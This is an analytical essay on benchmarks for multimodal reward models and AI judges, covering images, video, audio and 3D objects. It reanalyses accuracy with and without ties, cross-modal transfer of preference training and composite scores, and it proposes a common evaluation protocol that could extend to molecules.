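The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the evaluators that Jin and colleagues tested, excluding their own. The last column excludes every item that people called a tie. The share of ties is calculated from the published percentages.

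| Task | Items | Ties | Generators | Accuracy with ties | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 417 | 12% | 15 | 67.3 | 78.4 |
| Images | 509 | 13% | 27 | 55.3 | 64.6 |
| Video | 529 | 12% | 8 | 55.6 | 66.6 |
| 3D objects | 302 | 13% | 1 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Image editing | 229 | 10% | 10 | 48.6 | 58.1 |
| Audio | 411 | 4% | 1 | 34.8 | 52.6 |

Much of the variation in the fifth column has causes other than how well evaluators understand each medium. In audio, for example, ties are rare, so an evaluator that guessed at random and never answered "tie" would get about 48% right. The evaluators averaged only 34.8%, so they must often have answered "tie" when people had a preference. Without ties, they averaged 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

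The audio average also comes from only six evaluators, because most of the others can't process sound, while the 3D average comes from 35. This difference doesn't explain the low audio result. Without ties, the same six averaged 63.6% on both images and 3D objects, so they were much worse at audio. Jin and colleagues also list 3D among the tasks where evaluators do notably worse, but these figures give little support for that, since evaluators did about as well on 3D objects as on images.

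How often an AI judge agrees with people depends as much on the difficulty of the pairs as on the medium. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build 3D scenes, had three people compare each of 150 pairs. The best AI judge, GPT-5.6-terra, agreed with the majority on 83.0% of the 147 pairs that had a majority verdict. On the 70 pairs that three AI judges had scored within 10 points of each other, it agreed on only 68.6%, which implies about 96% on the remaining 77. A 3D benchmark could therefore look easy or hard depending on how many close pairs it includes.

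People also agree with each other less in some media. In *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou et al., 2024), ten annotators compared 100 pairs in each of eight tasks. Agreement was 73.2% for text, 63.2% for images, 60.8% for video and 58.7% for audio, although the figures are too imprecise to rank the last three. If every pair in a task divided the raters in the same proportion, the best possible evaluator would match about 84% of individual votes on text, 76% on images, 73% on video and 71% on audio. An accuracy of 70% would be close to the limit for audio but well below it for text. Omni-RewardBench discards disputed items, which raises these limits by an amount that probably differs between tasks.

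### Whether preferences transfer between modalities

If preferences learned from one medium carried over to another, developers could make up for scarce 3D or audio data with plentiful text and image data. Jin and colleagues tested this by training one model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, on different kinds of preference data. The first two columns of results include ties, and the rest exclude them.

| Training data | Images, with ties | 3D, with ties | Text | Images | Video | 3D | Audio |
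|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 37.1 | 74.0 | 58.5 | 61.2 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Text | 45.4 | 49.7 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 56.1 | 58.1 |
| Answers about images | 41.5 | 51.0 | 85.8 | 47.6 | 54.9 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| Generated images and video | 58.9 | 67.6 | 59.8 | 67.8 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 58.8 |
| All of these | 58.4 | 67.9 | 85.8 | 67.1 | 72.8 | 77.7 | 66.4 |

With ties included, training on text seems to help a great deal with 3D objects, raising accuracy from 37.1% to 49.7%. Most of that gain disappears when ties are excluded. People had a preference on 264 of the 302 3D items, and the untrained model picked the right object on 145 of those when it had to choose. Those choices alone would have given it a score of 48.0% across all 302 items. Its actual score was lower because it could also answer "tie" and often did so wrongly.

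The trained versions handle ties differently. They score each output separately, and the researchers chose the tie threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test, as with VideoReward. This change alone could produce most of the 12.6-point gain. For video, training on text raised accuracy from 39.7% to 43.9% with ties included but lowered it from 61.2% to 49.8% without them.

The gain from training on generated images and video is much more convincing. 3D accuracy without ties rose by 22.4 points, although the training data contained no 3D objects. The gain is probably too large to be chance, even if the items come from only about 70 pairs of objects. A likely explanation is that the evaluator receives 3D objects as pictures, so what it has learned about attractive and faithful pictures applies directly. The same training may not help with faults that aren't visible in the pictures,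 such as the mismatches between shape and texture that ImageReward missed in the Eval3D study.

Image reward models built on CLIP, a different kind of network, show a similar pattern. HPS v2 and PickScore were trained only on preferences between images, but on Omni-RewardBench they picked the preferred 3D object 70.5% and 67.1% of the time and the preferred video 73.6% and 76.0% of the time, excluding ties. The Omni-RewardBench paper has no results for CLIP without preference training, so some of this accuracy may come from CLIP's general ability to match pictures with text.

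After the model learned to judge answers about images, its accuracy at judging generated images fell from 58.5% to 47.6%, slightly below chance. Being able to spot a false statement about a photograph evidently doesn't enable a model to spot a deformed hand in a generated image. A high score on a benchmark of answers about images is therefore weak evidence that a judge can evaluate an image generator.

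Training on images and video also lowered accuracy on text by 14 points. Training on every kind of data avoided this loss and kept nearly all the gains on images, video and 3D objects, so one model can learn to judge several media without getting much worse at any of them. On most tasks, however, the mixture did little better than training on the best single kind of data.

All of these results come from one base model, which could already process images, video and sound. Preference training may have taught it new judgements or only helped it use what it already knew. A stronger model may have less to gain. GPT-4o, which Jin and colleagues prompted as a judge but didn't train, picked the preferred 3D object 77.7% of the time, the same as MiniCPM-o-2.6 after training on all the data. The experiment also combined about 70,000 image pairs with 12,000 video pairs, so we can't tell which of the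 two helped with 3D.

Other evidence on transfer is weaker. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026) describes UnifiedReward as the first reward model trained jointly on generating and understanding images and video, with each helping the other. On Omni-RewardBench, UnifiedReward had the highest video accuracy of any evaluator, 79.8% without ties, but only 46.9% on edited images. Jin and colleagues also found that evaluators that do well on one kind of generated output tend to do well on the others, with correlations mostly between 0.7 and 0.8, though this could simply be because larger models are better at everything.

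### Suites for models that answer in several media

Omni-RewardBench compares outputs of the same kind, but some AI systems can answer one request with text, a picture and sound together. Ji and colleagues' eval-anything tests such systems. One part has 164 questions that require combining text, sound, and either pictures or video. The generation part has 100 prompts per medium and grades whether each output follows the instructions, whether the system chose suitable media, and whether the outputs fit together. To decide which media are suitable, 25 people voted on the combination they would want for each prompt.

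The generation score adds up the three pairings of text, pictures and sound:

$$S=\sum_{i,j}\tfrac12\,\alpha\,(S_i+S_j)\,S_{ij}$$

Here $S_i$ and $S_j$ are scores from 0 to 10 for how well the outputs in two media follow the prompt, $S_{ij}$ measures how well they fit together, and $\alpha$ is higher when more people voted for the system's choice of media. GPT-4o scored 9.51 for text, 9.70 for pictures and 6.64 for sound. Its fit scores were 0.51 for text and pictures, 0.56 for text and sound, and 0.67 for pictures and sound. With $\alpha=0.266$, its total score was 3.96.

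Multiplying these scores together makes the total hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, scored 3.08, just ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 3.05, although Gemini followed instructions better in all three media. Llama led because its outputs fitted together better in two of the three pairings and its choice of media was slightly more popular. The program that measures fit agrees with people only 66.4% of the time, so such a small lead is weak evidence that Llama is better.

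This comparison also doesn't reveal much about image generators, because all seven systems called the same outside programs to make pictures and sound. Their picture scores ranged only from 9.30 to 9.70. The differences come mainly from the language models that decided what to request. To measure the effect of preference training on an image generator, a developer would have to keep the language model fixed and change the generator.

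*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 combinations of input and output, such as text to video or silent video to sound. It collects 1,500 requests with four responses to each and compares five AI judges with human experts. With ties included, a majority vote of the five judges matched people on 66.6% of pairs of written answers about media, but only 53.4% of pairs of generated media.

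Pu and colleagues report that agreement with people falls as outputs move from text and images to video and audio. Results for single tasks don't always follow this trend. With a checklist for each request, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched people on 46.4% of image pairs and 62.8% of video pairs made from text. As on Omni-RewardBench, such differences may depend as much on which pairs were compared as on the medium.

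The study shows why a shared suite can't simply apply the same criteria to everything. Its six general criteria include coherence, clarity and completeness, which suit an essay better than a soundtrack. When a criterion didn't fit, people chose the output they liked better overall, while AI judges often called a tie. Using the six criteria instead of one overall verdict cut GPT-4o's accuracy on edited videos from 78.0% to 3.2% but barely changed Gemini 1.5 Pro's, so the effect depends on the judge.

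The same team's OmniArena ranks generators with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On generated media, its choices matched human preferences on only 53% to 55% of pairs, with ties included. Enough comparisons would average out random mistakes, but not the systematic biases and invented details that Pu and colleagues found in the judges' explanations.

Newer work fills particular gaps. *Omni-RRM* (2026) presents another general reward model and criticises existing ones for their incomplete coverage of modalities. Multimodal RewardBench 2, by Hu and colleagues, covers text and images together but no video, audio or 3D. *VA-Judger* (2026) addresses video with sound, and points out that earlier general reward models did not learn from comparisons of the two together. Such comparisons can catch mismatches between good video and good audio, such as a dog barking with its mouth shut.

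Separate scores can catch that fault only if one of them measures the match. *OmniNFT* (2026), which trains a generator of video with sound, includes such a measure along with scores for picture quality, sound quality and agreement with the prompt. However, it uses the video-quality, audio-prompt and synchronisation measures as both training rewards and test scores. The paper also reports measures that it did not train on, such as VBench, which are better evidence of progress.

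### Molecules

Jin and colleagues compare 13 benchmarks, including their own, and none covers molecules. Ji and colleagues' suite and *Judge Anything* do not cover them either. The data Jin and colleagues would like to add includes thermal images, radar, tables and time series, but no chemical data.

Omni-RewardBench's format could easily accommodate molecules. The prompt could be a protein, the outputs two molecules, and the criterion "binds more strongly". The Novartis chemists' choices already have nearly this form. But the label would have to come from a measurement instead of a vote, and the evaluator would need more information than drawings of the two molecules.

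### One suite or several

The best argument for a single suite is that it can reveal side effects. A team that trained MiniCPM-o-2.6 on images and video and tested it only on those would have missed the 14-point loss on text. A suite with mixed outputs can also reveal faults that occur only between media, like the mistimed bark. Using the same evaluators and rules for ties on every task also makes at least some differences between media easier to explain.

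A single suite is also slower to update. Image generators can outgrow a test within a year or two, as happened with GenEval, while a measured binding strength stays valid. If the organisers replace only the image items, new overall scores can't be compared with old ones, but if they wait until everything is ready, the image results go out of date. They may also include a weak test for a modality with few specialists just to complete the set, such as a 3D task with one generator and no access to the shape.

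Comparing how a new benchmark and an older one rank the same models gives a rough idea of whether one could replace the other. Jin and colleagues ranked ten models on Omni-RewardBench and on VL-RewardBench, which tests judgements of answers about images. The rank correlation was 0.46. That figure is imprecise with only ten models, but it gives no reason to think either test could replace the other.

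Separate tests under common rules therefore seem better for generators. An image developer needs a detailed test of images much more than an average score that includes audio. A shared suite makes more sense for evaluators that are said to work in every medium, because it can test whether they do.

### What a common protocol could fix

A protocol could let each field choose its own prompts and criteria while requiring the same kind of record for every item. The examples below are invented.

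| | Image | Video with sound | 3D object | Molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Text prompt | Text prompt | Text prompt or picture | Protein |
| What evaluators receive | Full-size images | Whole clips with sound | Fixed views and the 3D file | Structures in three dimensions |
| Criterion | Are there exactly three dogs? | Does the bark match the mouth? | Does the shape match the texture? | Which binds more strongly? |
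| Source of the label | Separate votes | Separate votes | Votes and a geometric check | Laboratory measurement |

Test suites must use the same number of outputs per item or report the score for guessing. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces tests in which an evaluator ranks several responses, and its best model picks the best of four on 50.7% of video items. This is about twice the chance rate for four responses, but about equal to the chance rate for two. Scores also depend on how the evaluator receives the outputs. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 71.6% when it compared two outputs and 53.3% when it scored each one separately.

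Benchmark creators should publish every rater's vote, along with a description of the raters and their instructions. A majority label doesn't show whether raters nearly all agreed or were almost evenly split. Collecting many votes on every item would be expensive, but a sample of items is enough to estimate how much people agree. Ji and colleagues' check, with ten people and 100 pairs per task, takes 1,000 judgements per task, or a little over eight hours of work at 30 seconds each.

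The simplest rule for ties is to report accuracy with and without them, and to state how many there were. Researchers should choose the tie threshold for scoring models on separate items. Choosing it on the test itself, as Jin and colleagues do, gives a scoring model an advantage over a judge that has to decide on its own when two outputs are equally good.

A test should also include generators that the evaluator has never seen. Omni-RewardBench takes some of its images from HPD v2, which also supplied 50,000 of the pairs that Jin and colleagues used for training, so its image task is a weak test of new sources. *WorldReward* (2026), on video that responds to camera movements, partly addresses this problem by testing on new source images, captions and camera paths. An evaluator can't succeed on this test by memorising prompts, but it could still succeed by recognising the style of a familiar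 generator.

Pairs from a single generator, as in Omni-RewardBench's 3D and audio tasks, remove that shortcut but cover only one generator's faults. A good test needs both kinds of pairs, with results reported separately for each.

Results should also stay separate for each quality. Ji and colleagues offer a workable model. Their annotators grade every medium on a few common qualities, such as agreement with the prompt, and add others where they make sense, such as natural motion for video. When a benchmark combines such grades into one score, its weights decide some of the winners. *WorldReasonBench* gives reasoning a weight of 0.4 and gives consistency and aesthetics 0.3 each. A video that gets the events wrong but is consistent and beautiful, with grades of 2, 5 and 5, would score 3.8. A plainer one that gets them mostly right, with grades of 4, 4 and 3, would score 3.7.

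An average over several media needs even more care, because it may cover different tasks for different evaluators. On Omni-RewardBench with ties, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest overall score, 66.5% against GPT-4o's 64.6%, but its average covers only seven tasks. GPT-4o's average also includes the two audio tasks, where scores are lower. On the seven tasks that both completed, GPT-4o averages 67.8% and comes first.
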